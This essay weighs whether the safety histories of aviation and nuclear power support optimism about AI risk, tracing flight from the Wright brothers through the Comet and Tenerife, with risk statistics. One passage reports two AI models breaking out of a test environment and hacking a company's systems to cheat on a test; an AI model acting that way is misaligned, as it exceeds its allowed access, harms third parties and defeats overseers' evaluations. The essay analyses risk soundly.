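# Do the Safety Records of Aviation and Nuclear Power Support Optimism About AI Risk?

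## The argument from past technologies

The argument from past technologies is that artificial intelligence (AI) will follow the same pattern as aircraft, cars and other machines, which killed many people when they were new and became much safer over the following decades. Commercial aviation is the favourite example, since jet flights are now so safe that most passengers give the danger little thought. Nuclear power fits the argument less well, because it has fewer accidents but a bad one has far wider consequences.

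Critics reply that engineers learned to make aircraft safe by studying crashes, and that this method works only if someone survives the failures and the machine does not work against its makers. Some think advanced AI could lead to a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system.

### Who makes the argument

Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has repeatedly made the comparison with aircraft. In a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a superintelligent system to take over the world if its makers get it even slightly wrong. He compared this to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without testing it, and hope it worked. Airliners became "super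 safe", he said, through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". He argued that anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing one that doesn't takes expertise. He called AI safety "a complicated engineering problem that we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system.

TIME's editors inserted a note in that answer, saying that the trial and error behind aviation's present safety had killed thousands of passengers. LeCun's comparison leaves out these deaths, though he had not claimed that aviation became safe without them. Much of the dispute is about whether people could survive the equivalent failures with AI.

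LeCun went further in July 2025, in a conference conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said that an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next jetliner is to blow up. He expected engineers to progress gradually, building systems at the level of a rat or a cat before any at the level of a human. These systems would pursue set objectives within guardrails they cannot break, though he granted that how to choose the objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem". His comparison therefore sets a forecast about a design that does not exist yet against the record of a mature product that has been in use for decades.

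Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had used early aviation for a bolder claim in an interview with Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer. The German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* published the interview on 28 February 2016, a date that CNNMoney's *Mark Zuckerberg ‘very concerned’ about ISIS threats* (2016) confirms. Zuckerberg said people would work out how to make AI safe along the way. The worries of the day reminded him of somebody in the 1800s fretting that planes might one day exist and might crash. He said people built planes first and took care of flight safety afterwards, and that nobody would ever have built one if they had put safety first. In the same interview, as Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* reported, he took it as the default that machines serve humans "unless we really mess something up". Zuckerberg's version of the argument treats early safety work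 as an obstacle, while LeCun's allows for a great deal of it before anyone deploys a dangerous system.

Bill Gates stated the argument plainly in a July 2023 blog post, excerpted in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Calls AI's Risks 'Real But Manageable'*. He wrote that the best reason to believe that people can manage the risks of AI is that "we have done it before", and used the car as his example. In a longer extract at OODA Loop, he says that the first car crash came soon after the first cars, and that people responded with speed limits, safety standards, licences and drunk-driving laws rather than a ban.

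Three years later Gates had lost much of that confidence. In an August 2026 essay he wrote that there is no plan to ease the world into the AI era (Pringle, *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, 2026). He now thinks earlier technological revolutions are a poor analogy, because they took generations and eventually created new work for human minds, which AI can replace (Axios, *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, 2026). This objection is mainly about jobs and speed, and it leaves open whether engineers can make AI itself safe. He still draws on the precedents in proposing an international body with elements of nuclear inspection and aviation regulation.

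LeCun has not changed his position. At the VivaTech fair in Paris in 2026, he added the printing press and email to his list of precedents, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He argued that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisted the printing press, but mass literacy and the Enlightenment still followed. He also said that email brought spam and scams, and that people fixed those too.

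### The premises

Set out step by step, the argument has four premises.

1. Earlier technologies were dangerous when they were new.
2. They became safe.
3. Identifiable methods made them safe, among them testing, accident investigation, redesign and regulation.
4. Those methods will work for AI.

If all four claims hold and people apply the methods, AI will become safe. The first two are about history, and they are easy to accept for aircraft, though a list of technologies still in everyday use favours the ones that turned out well. The third is about causes. It makes the argument more than a trend extended from one set of machines to another, because one can then ask what each method needs to work and whether AI meets those needs.

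People who agree that flying is safe disagree about why. In April 2023 LeCun wrote that people are not afraid of flying "because engineers have made airliners very safe", and asked why AI engineers should be more scared of AI than aircraft engineers were of flying. Elon Musk replied, according to Benzinga, that planes used to crash frequently until the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which kept manufacturers and airlines from cutting corners. Thompson similarly argued in 2025 that aviation is among the most heavily regulated industries in the world, while AI had next to no regulation.

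LeCun replied that the difference is smaller than it looks. An AI system that reads medical images or helps to drive a car has to pass careful tests and win government approval. Chatbots face no such process, he said, because the risk of major harm from them is small, and after two years of wide use "the world has not ended". His point about regulated systems is a fair correction, but his reassurance about chatbots has held up less well. In July 2026, as Pringle recounts, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. The break-in was not a catastrophe, but it involved general-purpose models, the kind LeCun thought did not need an approval process.

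Most of the disagreement is over the fourth premise, which one can accept for some AI systems and doubt for others. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, does this in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that the best analogy "at least at the current stage" is to cars, airplanes or drugs, which a modern economy cannot do without but which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. He would therefore model AI regulation on the FAA, with compulsory outside testing and a government power to block a release. But he thinks the strongest systems may, "perhaps relatively soon", have more in common with "weaponizable nuclear materials" and endanger humanity as a whole. As an example of a danger that may prove harder to manage, he gives biological attack, where the attacker has a strong advantage over the defender.

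The second comparison is with bomb material, not power stations. Reactor operators can learn from accidents, but the main task with bomb material is to keep it from people who would misuse it. In effect, Amodei puts AI in one reference class now and another later, where a reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. He does not want to legislate for the later stage yet, because rules written too early tend to miss the real dangers. He would rather prepare to respond faster when new dangers appear. This policy also relies on learning from experience, and it works if the change from something like an aircraft to something like plutonium is visible in time to act on it.

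### Hazard, risk and reliability

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the words "hazard", "risk" and "reliability". A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as jet fuel or a reactor core. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Reliability is narrower. It is how rarely a system fails, which engineers state per hour, per flight or per year of use. LeCun's jetliner comparison concerns how often things go wrong, but it lacks a unit for AI. An airliner's chance of blowing up is measured per flight, while the chance that "some AI system" does something dangerous could be per day, per system or over all time, and the answers would differ enormously.

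High reliability does not guarantee low risk. Suppose an aircraft carrying 100 people crashes once in a million flights, killing everyone aboard. Multiplying the probability by the deaths gives one expected death per 10,000 flights. Now suppose an AI system is equally reliable, failing once in a million uses, but a failure kills all eight billion people on Earth. The same calculation gives 8,000 expected deaths per use. Such a disaster is an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, so nobody can learn from it and try again.

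### Three kinds of optimism

Optimism about AI risk may mean believing that people can reduce the risk, that it will eventually become tolerable, or that it will become tolerable without an intolerable disaster first. People switch between these claims, but the history of aviation supports some more than others.

The claim that people can reduce the risk is modest, since better testing could halve a danger and still leave it far too high. The modern airliner suggests that the risk will eventually become tolerable, and most people take LeCun to mean this when he talks about turbojets. A much stronger claim is that the harm done before then will also be tolerable. Aviation met that standard only in the sense that societies put up with thousands of deaths, spread over many crashes, and went on flying.

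LeCun does hold the stronger view. In a post quoted in a discussion under an Effective Altruism Forum article by jai, he wrote that almost everyone considers the safety of superhuman AI an "eminently doable" task, and that "almost no one" expects an imperfect job to doom the human race. He thinks imperfect safety would leave a risk worth the benefits, "like driving, flying, or paying online". His fellow laureates Hinton and Bengio disagree with him about the existential danger, so "almost no one" is too strong. His argument also depends on failures being limited to something like the occasional crash, because someone who thinks imperfect safety could mean extinction can't be relaxed about decades of fine tuning.

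A risk can fall every year and still be large in total, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% in the first year and engineers halve it every year after that. By the eleventh year it is about one in 10,000, but the chance of at least one disaster over the whole period is about 19%, most of it from the first two years. After a plane crash, investigators can study what happened and safety can keep improving. If the disaster is an existential catastrophe, there is a nearly one in five chance that nobody reaches the safer years.

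### What a record without failures can show

LeCun's remark that the world has not ended appeals to a record with no failures. The rule of three is a standard way to estimate how high the failure rate could still be, given such a record. If none of n trials has failed, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and explained it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting complication rates of zero for new keyhole operations.

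The derivation is short. Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. The chance of no failure in one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A higher p makes a clean run less likely, so one looks for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, p is close to 3/n when n is above about 30. Even at 20 trials, 3/n gives 15%, while the exact formula gives 14%.

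After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 3 in 1,000. After 1,000,000, it is 3 in 1,000,000. These are the highest failure rates that fit the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower, even zero. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 120 in 1,000.

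A clean record cannot, by itself, rule out a failure over an equal amount of future use. If the failure rate were at the bound of 3 in a million, a second million trials would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Counting smaller units, such as conversations with a chatbot instead of years, does not help, because the lower bound for each conversation would be offset by the larger number of future conversations.

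The record for chatbots is very short. Two years without a catastrophe, the span LeCun mentioned, give an upper bound of 78% on the annual chance of one by the exact formula, and four years give 53%. These bounds show that a few years without a catastrophe can rule out only very high levels of risk, and they are not estimates of the danger itself. Confidence in AI therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as an understanding of how the systems work.

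The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and have the same chance of failure. A million flights of one type of airliner roughly meet these assumptions. AI developers replace their models every few months, and an old model's clean record is weaker evidence that its successor is safe when the successor has new capabilities.

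## Powered flight from 1903 to 1958

### The Wright brothers' method

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who built the first plane, spent three seasons learning to control gliders before they fitted an engine. This does not fit Zuckerberg's history, in which people built planes first and took care of safety afterwards. In a September 1900 letter to his father, reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wrights Write*, Wilbur said he would stay a few feet above soft sand, partly because he did not want to get hurt and partly because "a fall would stop my experimenting". A fuller text in Wright's *Letters from Wilbur Wright* adds that anyone who wants to work on the problem long enough to learn something "positively cannot take dangerous risks". Wilbur also wrote that he was building the machine to bear about five times his weight and testing every piece.

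The National Park Service's *Road to First Flight* reports that in 1900 the brothers flew their first glider mostly as a kite, loaded with sandbags and chains, while they worked the controls from the ground. It produced only two-thirds of the lift they had calculated from the tables of Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer who had died in a glider crash. A larger glider in 1901 produced only a third of the predicted lift and tended to slide sideways into the ground during turns. Wilbur came close to giving up. Instead, the brothers went home, built a wind tunnel and tested some 200 wing shapes, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

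The Wright brothers used their own figures to design their 1902 glider. After about 400 glides it still sometimes slid into the ground, so Orville suggested a movable tail and Wilbur linked it to the mechanism that twisted the wings. After another 600 glides, they were convinced that they had solved the problem of control. Their first attempt with an engine, on 14 December 1903, ended when Wilbur climbed too steeply, stalled and dropped into the sand. Three days later, after repairs, the brothers made four flights, the longest covering 852 feet in 59 seconds.

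The Wrights worked by trial and error, but they planned their tests to keep the errors small. A bad glide meant a few days of repairs, and they took bigger risks only after they understood the previous machine. By October 1905, Wilbur could fly in circles for 38 minutes.

### The first deaths

The first person to die in an aeroplane crash was Thomas Selfridge, an Army lieutenant who flew as Orville Wright's passenger at Fort Myer, Virginia, on 17 September 1908. The Army was considering buying the aircraft, and Orville had just fitted longer propellers for a speed trial. Flight Safety Foundation's *Propeller Failure Precipitated Wright Flyer Control Loss* (2003) reconstructs the crash from the Army's report. A propeller blade broke in flight, the rear rudder collapsed, and the aircraft dropped nose first from about 75 feet. Orville survived with a broken thigh and ribs.

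Lieutenant Frank Lahm, who had flown with Orville days before, interviewed about a dozen witnesses, measured the scene and examined the broken propeller. In February 1909 he finished what Smithsonian magazine's *The Father of Crash Investigation* (2018) calls the world's first aeroplane accident report. Lahm thought that vibration had made the propeller hit a wire bracing the rudder, but Wilbur inspected the wreck and concluded that one blade had split first and the imbalance had driven the other propeller into the wire. The brothers addressed both possible causes by strengthening the blades and bracing the propeller supports so that the blades could not reach the wires. Orville passed the Army's trials in July 1909.

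Other makers learned more slowly. In January 1910 the wings of a Blériot monoplane folded in a turn, killing the French pilot Léon Delagrange. Hubert Le Blon died in April after the same kind of failure, and Smithsonian magazine's *After Thomas Selfridge* reports that Blériot's company took another two years to modify the wing. Engineers can correct a design after a crash, but only if someone finds the cause and acts on it.

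By then flying had also become public entertainment. Frank Elser, a pilot who quit flying in late 1911, counted 102 deaths in Europe and the United States since 1908, including 64 in the first ten months of 1911, or about one every five days. In his account, excerpted in The Saturday Evening Post's *A Pilot Reflects, Then Grounds Himself*, spectators jeered a pilot named Frisbie until he took off in a dangerous wind and died. The Wrights had chosen to be cautious, but nothing required other pilots to do the same.

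### What flying the mail cost

The US Post Office kept one of the best early records of deaths in regular flying. Its own pilots carried the mail from August 1918 to September 1927, and USPS's *Airmail History in Pictures, 1918–1928* reports that 34 of about 200 died, or one in six. Air Mail Pioneers' *Fatalities in the Line of Duty*, which gives a date and a cause for each death, lists the same 34 pilots and nine other people, mostly mechanics and helpers. Smithsonian magazine's *Delivering the Mail Was Once One of the Riskiest Jobs in America* reports 32 deaths among roughly 230 pilots.

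Going by the hiring dates in USPS's *List of Airmail Pilots Employed by the Post Office Department*, four of the first 40 pilots hired died in the service: Carl Smith, Frank McCusker, Lyman Doty and Max Miller. This contradicts a popular story that most of the first 40 died. *The Air Mail Fiasco* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) gives a milder version, in which 12 of the first 40 had died by the end of 1920, including nine that year. Nine pilots did die in 1920, but eight of them joined after the first 40.

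Four in 40 still understates the job's danger, because many early pilots left within weeks, one of them after a day. Deaths per mile are a better measure. Neatorama's *The Suicide Club* (2016) gives one death for roughly every 115,000 miles flown in 1919. In 1925 the service flew about 2.5 million miles with one fatal accident, so the rate had fallen by a factor of about 20 in six years.

The fall was uneven. Nine pilots died in 1920 and eight in 1921. The service then went a year without a death, from July 1921 to July 1922, and officials were "jubilant", according to *Air mail completes year without a single fatality* (1922). Less than two months later, Walter Smith went into a spin after take-off and died, and five more pilots died in 1923.

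Several changes came at about the same time. The Post Office stopped flying the Junkers-Larsen JL-6, an all-metal German design, after losing seven people in three of the aircraft between September 1920 and February 1921. Two of the aircraft had caught fire in the air. Will Hays, who became Postmaster General in 1921, recalled in *The memoirs of Will H. Hays* (1955) that the department cut almost every route except the transcontinental one. The department also put up flashing beacons every three miles between the landing fields from Chicago to Cheyenne, and regular night flights began in July 1924.

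Engine failure also forced pilots to land. In the service's first year, it caused 37 forced landings in 1,208 flights, or about 3% of flights, and weather caused another 53. A veteran pilot's often quoted recollection exaggerates the risk, putting the chance of engine failure at fifty-fifty on any given flight.

### Why the industry asked for regulation

All but one of the 34 pilots died before the Air Commerce Act of May 1926, the first major federal law on flight safety, so the Act cannot explain most of the improvement in the mail service. The Post Office was a single operator with its own mechanics, airfields and budget, and it could change its practices without a new law. Private flying had no single operator who could do the same, because anyone could buy a war-surplus aircraft and sell rides in it.

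According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, companies that hoped to make money from aviation pressed the government for safety standards because they feared chaos from unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots. They had a commercial reason to want government rules, since a careful airline loses customers when a careless competitor crashes but cannot set rules for that competitor. The Kelly Act of 1925 drew big investors into the business by letting the Post Office hand its airmail routes to private contractors. The Coolidge Foundation argues that the act made some kind of federal regulation inevitable.

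The airlines were also too small and financially weak to run the chain of beacons and landing fields that the Post Office had built, according to EBSCO, and the Act gave that job to the government. The industry was therefore asking for a subsidy as well as regulation, which makes its enthusiasm less surprising. The idea of regulation was older than either law. The historian Sean Seyer, interviewed in the University of Kansas's *‘Sovereign Skies’ details America’s battle to enact civil aviation policy* (2021), traces it to the early recognition that aircraft would cross state and national borders.

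The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify that aircraft were fit to fly, set up airways with navigation aids, and investigate accidents. A new Aeronautics Branch did the work under William MacCracken, a lawyer and former Army flight instructor who had helped write the law. His first regulations, issued on 31 December 1926, covered interstate and foreign commerce. Pilots, mechanics and aircraft needed licences, and aircraft also needed identification numbers. Doctors chosen by the Branch examined the pilots. Existing operators had until 1 May 1927 to apply, and anyone who failed to do so faced a $500 fine.

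The Branch also began type certification, in which a regulator approves an aircraft's design before the aircraft may carry passengers. Certificate No. 1 went to the Buhl Airster, an open biplane with three seats. By June 1929 seven radio beacons marked continuous courses from Omaha to New York and from Key West to Havana. Pilots could tell from the beacons' tones whether they were on course, even when cloud or fog hid the lights on the ground.

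### Crashes that changed the rules

Flying remained dangerous, and the deaths of famous people did much to bring about the next changes. On 31 March 1931 a Fokker airliner of Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) lost a wing over Kansas. All eight people aboard died, including Knute Rockne, the University of Notre Dame's nationally famous football coach. The wing was wooden, and the usual explanation is that moisture had weakened its glued joints where inspectors could not see them. The Aeronautics Branch grounded aircraft of that type until operators had inspected them, and the airlines turned to all-metal designs such as the Boeing 247 and the Douglas DC-2. Public anger also pushed the Branch, which had kept its findings on individual crashes private, to disclose what it knew.

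Metal airliners could still get lost. On 6 May 1935 a TWA DC-2, low on fuel, hit the ground in Missouri while its pilot was trying to get below the fog. Five people died, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Bureau of Air Commerce (formerly the Branch) blamed the airline and the weather forecast, but a Senate committee blamed the Bureau and the state of its radio aids. The Bureau had been judging its own work, since it wrote the rules and ran the beacons as well as investigating the crashes.

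The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved these duties to a new Civil Aeronautics Authority, which also controlled fares and routes, and set up an Air Safety Board within it to investigate accidents independently. In June 1940 President Roosevelt abolished the board and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept investigation separate from the running of the airways. US airlines were then in a period of about 17 months without a fatal crash. It ended that August at Lovettsville, Virginia, where all 25 people aboard an airliner died, including another senator. Neither the months without a fatal crash nor the crash itself is enough to show whether abolishing the Air Safety Board made flying less safe.

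Air traffic grew after the war. On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. It was the first airline accident to kill more than 100. Both aircraft were working properly, but they had left the controlled airways for airspace where pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding one another, a rule that dated from when aircraft were slower and fewer. Congress paid for more radar and more controllers. In the spring of 1958 two collisions between airliners and military jets killed 61 people, and it became hard to defend dividing the airspace between civil and military authorities. The Federal Aviation Act, signed that August, created the Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration, and put it in charge of safety rules and of air traffic control for both civil and military aircraft. Accident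 investigation stayed with the Civil Aeronautics Board.

### How far the risk fell

The usual measure of airline safety is passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles, where one passenger-mile is one person carried one mile. On US domestic airlines the rate was roughly 28 in 1930, between 4 and 5 in 1938, and a little over 1 in 1950. At the 1930 rate, a passenger on a 1,000-mile trip had about one chance in 3,600 of dying. Rates for single years are unreliable because traffic was light enough for one crash to change them substantially. The rate was about 1 in 1939 and about 3 in 1940.

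For the end of the period, the Society of Actuaries' *Aviation Statistics* gives a rate of 0.0011 passenger deaths per 1,000 passenger-hours between 1952 and 1964. At an assumed average speed of 250 miles per hour, that is about 0.4 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles, or one death in roughly 230,000 passenger trips of 1,000 miles. These years include the first jets, so the rate for propeller airliners alone may differ somewhat.

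According to the same source, captains on scheduled domestic flights died at a rate of 0.0013 per 1,000 flying hours, or about one death in 770,000 hours. The 1919 air mail rate of one death in 115,000 miles is roughly one in 1,400 hours, if the planes averaged 80 miles per hour. An airline captain of the 1950s was therefore about 500 times less likely to die per hour of flying than an air mail pilot in 1919.

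### What made the difference

No experiment separated the causes, but the air mail deaths give a rough idea of what needed fixing. Going by the one-line descriptions in the Air Mail Pioneers list, nine of the 34 pilots died in fog, snow or other poor visibility. Eight died after a fire in the air, an engine failure or a broken part. Another eight stalled, spun or otherwise lost control with no mechanical fault mentioned. The remaining nine include men who hit a chimney, a radio mast and cables across a river. Better machines alone would not have prevented most of these deaths, and neither would better navigation or better training alone.

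The clearest evidence on pilots and their equipment comes from 1934, when the Roosevelt administration cancelled the private mail contracts over allegations of favouritism and had the Army fly the mail instead. The Army used the same airways and beacons, but its pilots had little practice in flying by instruments at night, and many of its aircraft lacked suitable instruments. By 9 March, less than three weeks after the Army took over, the death toll had reached 10, according to the San Diego Air and Space Museum's *Army Air Corp. Air Mail Accidents*. Winter storms made the flying more dangerous, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that lighted airways were of limited use to crews who had not trained for bad weather.

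Engineering gets the most credit for the response to the Rockne crash, and air traffic control for the response to the Grand Canyon collision. The effect of pilot licences is the hardest to isolate, because they were introduced in the same months as aircraft inspections and new beacons. Law worked largely through the other three. It funded navigation aids, kept some unfit pilots and aircraft out of commercial service, and assigned responsibility for explaining each crash. Musk's claim that planes crashed often until the FAA was created gets the dates wrong, since most of the improvement came before 1958. However, federal regulators had already been at work for 32 years by then.

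### Who took the risk

Most of those who died had chosen to fly. Nancy Pope, a curator at the National Postal Museum, told Smithsonian magazine that the mail pilots "all understood the bargain they had made". But the Post Office did not always let them judge the risk for themselves. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Airmail Pilots*, it fired two pilots in July 1919 for refusing to take off in a storm, and the others went on strike. The department then agreed not to order flights in severe weather unless the local field manager had first flown the route himself.

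Passengers knew less about the risks than pilots did. The people on Rockne's flight could not inspect the glue inside the wing, and those above the Grand Canyon probably did not know that nobody on the ground was keeping the two aircraft apart. But they had bought tickets when flying was widely known to be dangerous, and people who thought the danger too great could take the train. Bystanders on the ground seldom died. The worst airline crash of the period killed 128 people, and the rest of the country could find out why and decide whether to keep flying.

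## How jet airliners became reliable

A passenger who boarded an airliner between 1968 and 1977 had about one chance in 350,000 of dying on the flight. By 2018–2022 the chance was about one in 13.7 million, or 39 times smaller. These are worldwide estimates by Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his former student Jan Reig Torra. MIT News' *Study* gives the whole series:

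| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Barnett prefers deaths per boarding to deaths per mile because it measures a passenger's odds of dying on a flight. The count includes deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents. The risk has fallen by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade. Barnett's slides on richer countries, hosted by the aviation research group NEXTOR (2019), show a fall from one death in 400,000 flights in the 1960s to one in 22 million in 2008–2015.

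The improvement is uneven. In 2018–2022, passengers in the countries with the worst records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the countries with the best. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, so the aircraft alone can't explain the gap. In the safer countries, deaths are now so rare that one crash dominates the figures. The two safest groups of countries had 153 passenger deaths in those five years, 123 of them in a single China Eastern crash in 2022. A passenger's risk of death in these countries was about one in 80 million boardings, and would have been about one in 400 million without that crash.

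### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first pressurised jet airliner, began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952. Pressurising the cabin on each flight stretches the fuselage slightly, and the fuselage relaxes as the plane descends. Repeating this enough times will crack the metal, a process engineers call fatigue.

Exactly a year later a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing 43 people, and investigators blamed the storm. On 10 January 1954 another Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35. The Comets stopped flying while de Havilland modified every part it thought might have caused the crash, including the controls, engines and wings. Nobody suspected fatigue in the cabin, so the company did not modify the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March, and sixteen days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

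British investigators then put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and pumped more water in and out of the cabin to simulate flights. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a failure would tear the cabin instead of blowing it apart. The fuselage had already made 1,230 real flights, and it split after another 1,830 simulated ones. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft only 900. The result also helped searchers decide where to look for the missing wreckage off Elba, and within hours they recovered a piece of the cabin roof with clear signs of fatigue.

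De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin at higher pressures than the rules required, and in 1953 a test fuselage lasted 16,000 pressure cycles, well beyond the aircraft's planned life of 10,000. But the company had already used that fuselage for a strength test at twice the normal pressure. The overload had permanently changed the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had been through this, so the test fuselage was tougher than the ones passengers flew in. Since 1956, British rules have required makers to carry out fatigue tests on a cabin that they have not used for strength tests.

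The Comets' windows had rounded corners with a radius of three inches, although people often blame the crashes on square windows. The Elba aircraft first broke at a window in the roof that covered a radio aerial, and the fuselage in the tank split at an escape hatch. Nobody found out where the Naples aircraft broke.

The story is still partly right, because the corners of the passenger windows were weak. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, put another Comet through 11,319 pressure cycles and found cracks at nine windows and two escape hatches, but none at the aerial windows. The cracks started at rivet holes near the corners. By the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long, the metal had used up about 90% of its life, so if an inspector missed the crack, the metal might fail before the next inspection.

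Atkinson and colleagues applied only cabin pressure, while the earlier tank test had also loaded the wings. The first failure came after about twice as many cycles as in the tank test. They concluded that the simplifications that make such tests practical are likely to make an aircraft seem longer-lived than it is.

De Havilland published what it had learned and discussed it with other manufacturers, according to *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. The company had designed the Comet on the "safe-life" principle, which means replacing or repairing a part before it is expected to crack. Boeing and other manufacturers of the time assumed that cracks would appear and used "fail-safe" designs, which give the load another path when they do.

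Fail-safe designs could also fail. In April 1988 an 18-foot section of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 over Hawaii, and a flight attendant was swept out and died. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) explains that metal straps divided the 737's skin into small panels so that a tear would open one panel and stop. On this plane, however, salt water had got between the layers of metal, and the skin had cracked in many places. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, in which a reasonable engineering belief turns out to be false. He argues that nobody can predict such accidents, but engineers can learn a great deal from them.

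### Tenerife and crew training

The deadliest accident in aviation history involved two mechanically sound Boeing 747s. On 27 March 1977 a bomb at another airport diverted both to the small airport on Tenerife, where cloud covered the runway. A KLM 747 began its take-off while a Pan Am 747 was still taxiing towards it on the same runway. The collision killed 583 people.

The KLM captain began his takeoff without permission. As the aircraft started to move, his copilot radioed that they were "now at take-off", which the controller understood to mean that they were waiting in position. The controller told them to stand by. At the same moment the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway, and the two messages interfered, producing a shrill noise in the KLM cockpit. The KLM flight engineer heard enough of the next exchange to ask whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear, and the captain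 replied emphatically that it was.

Neither of the other two men objected again, and the aircraft collided about 13 seconds later. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, the Spanish investigators thought the captain's great prestige may have made it hard for the other two to imagine that he could be so wrong. He also had a reason to hurry, because he could face prosecution if his crew exceeded new Dutch limits on working hours, which were meant to keep crews from flying tired.

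The Flight Safety Foundation presents Tenerife as a lesson in what happens when communication breaks down. Airlines responded to accidents of this kind with crew resource management, which trains junior crew to speak up and captains to listen. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm) traces the training to a 1979 workshop at NASA, which had studied the causes of many crashes. It also cites a 1978 United Airlines crash in which the captain did not act on what his crew told him and the flight engineer was not assertive enough. United began the first full American programme in 1981. Some pilots dismissed the early courses as "charm school".

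Helmreich and colleagues think accident rates will never show how many lives the training has saved, because crashes are so rare and courses differ so much. Observers on ordinary flights did find that crews behaved differently after training that included simulator practice and refresher courses. However, a small group of pilots at every airline rejected the ideas, and support among the others declined over the years. The American courses also worked less well in countries where juniors rarely question their superiors.

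### Learning without a crash

Airlines can also learn from mistakes that do no harm, if the people who make them are willing to report them. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood how low they were cleared to fly. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ridge, but United had warned only its own pilots.

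The FAA set up a national reporting system the following year. Many pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can reveal a problem without showing how common it is.

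A regulator that investigates a crash may have helped to cause it, as a Senate committee concluded about the 1935 crash that killed Senator Cutting. The United States now leaves investigations to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which began work in 1967 and has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, since 1975. After an airliner landed on top of a commuter aircraft waiting on a Los Angeles runway in 1991, the board blamed the managers of the local control tower and faulted the FAA's oversight of air traffic control, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737-300 and Fairchild Metroliner SA-227-AC*. The board can recommend changes, but only the FAA can make them compulsory.

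In 1998 the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to look for dangers in their combined data before anyone died. Its members study accidents, voluntary reports and recordings from routine flights, then agree on which fixes would reduce risk the most. The team aimed to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years and reported a fall of 83%. It wasn't responsible for the whole fall, because the risk worldwide was already halving every decade. But competing companies did share evidence of their own mistakes, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected rivals or regulators to use it against them.

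### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators also expect a new airliner to be extremely reliable before it carries its first passenger. The target is for a failure that could destroy the aircraft to happen no more than about once in a billion flight-hours.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from past accidents and a rough assumption. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators supposed that an aircraft has about 100 different failures that could destroy it. For a new aircraft to do no worse than before, each of these failures could happen at most once per billion hours.

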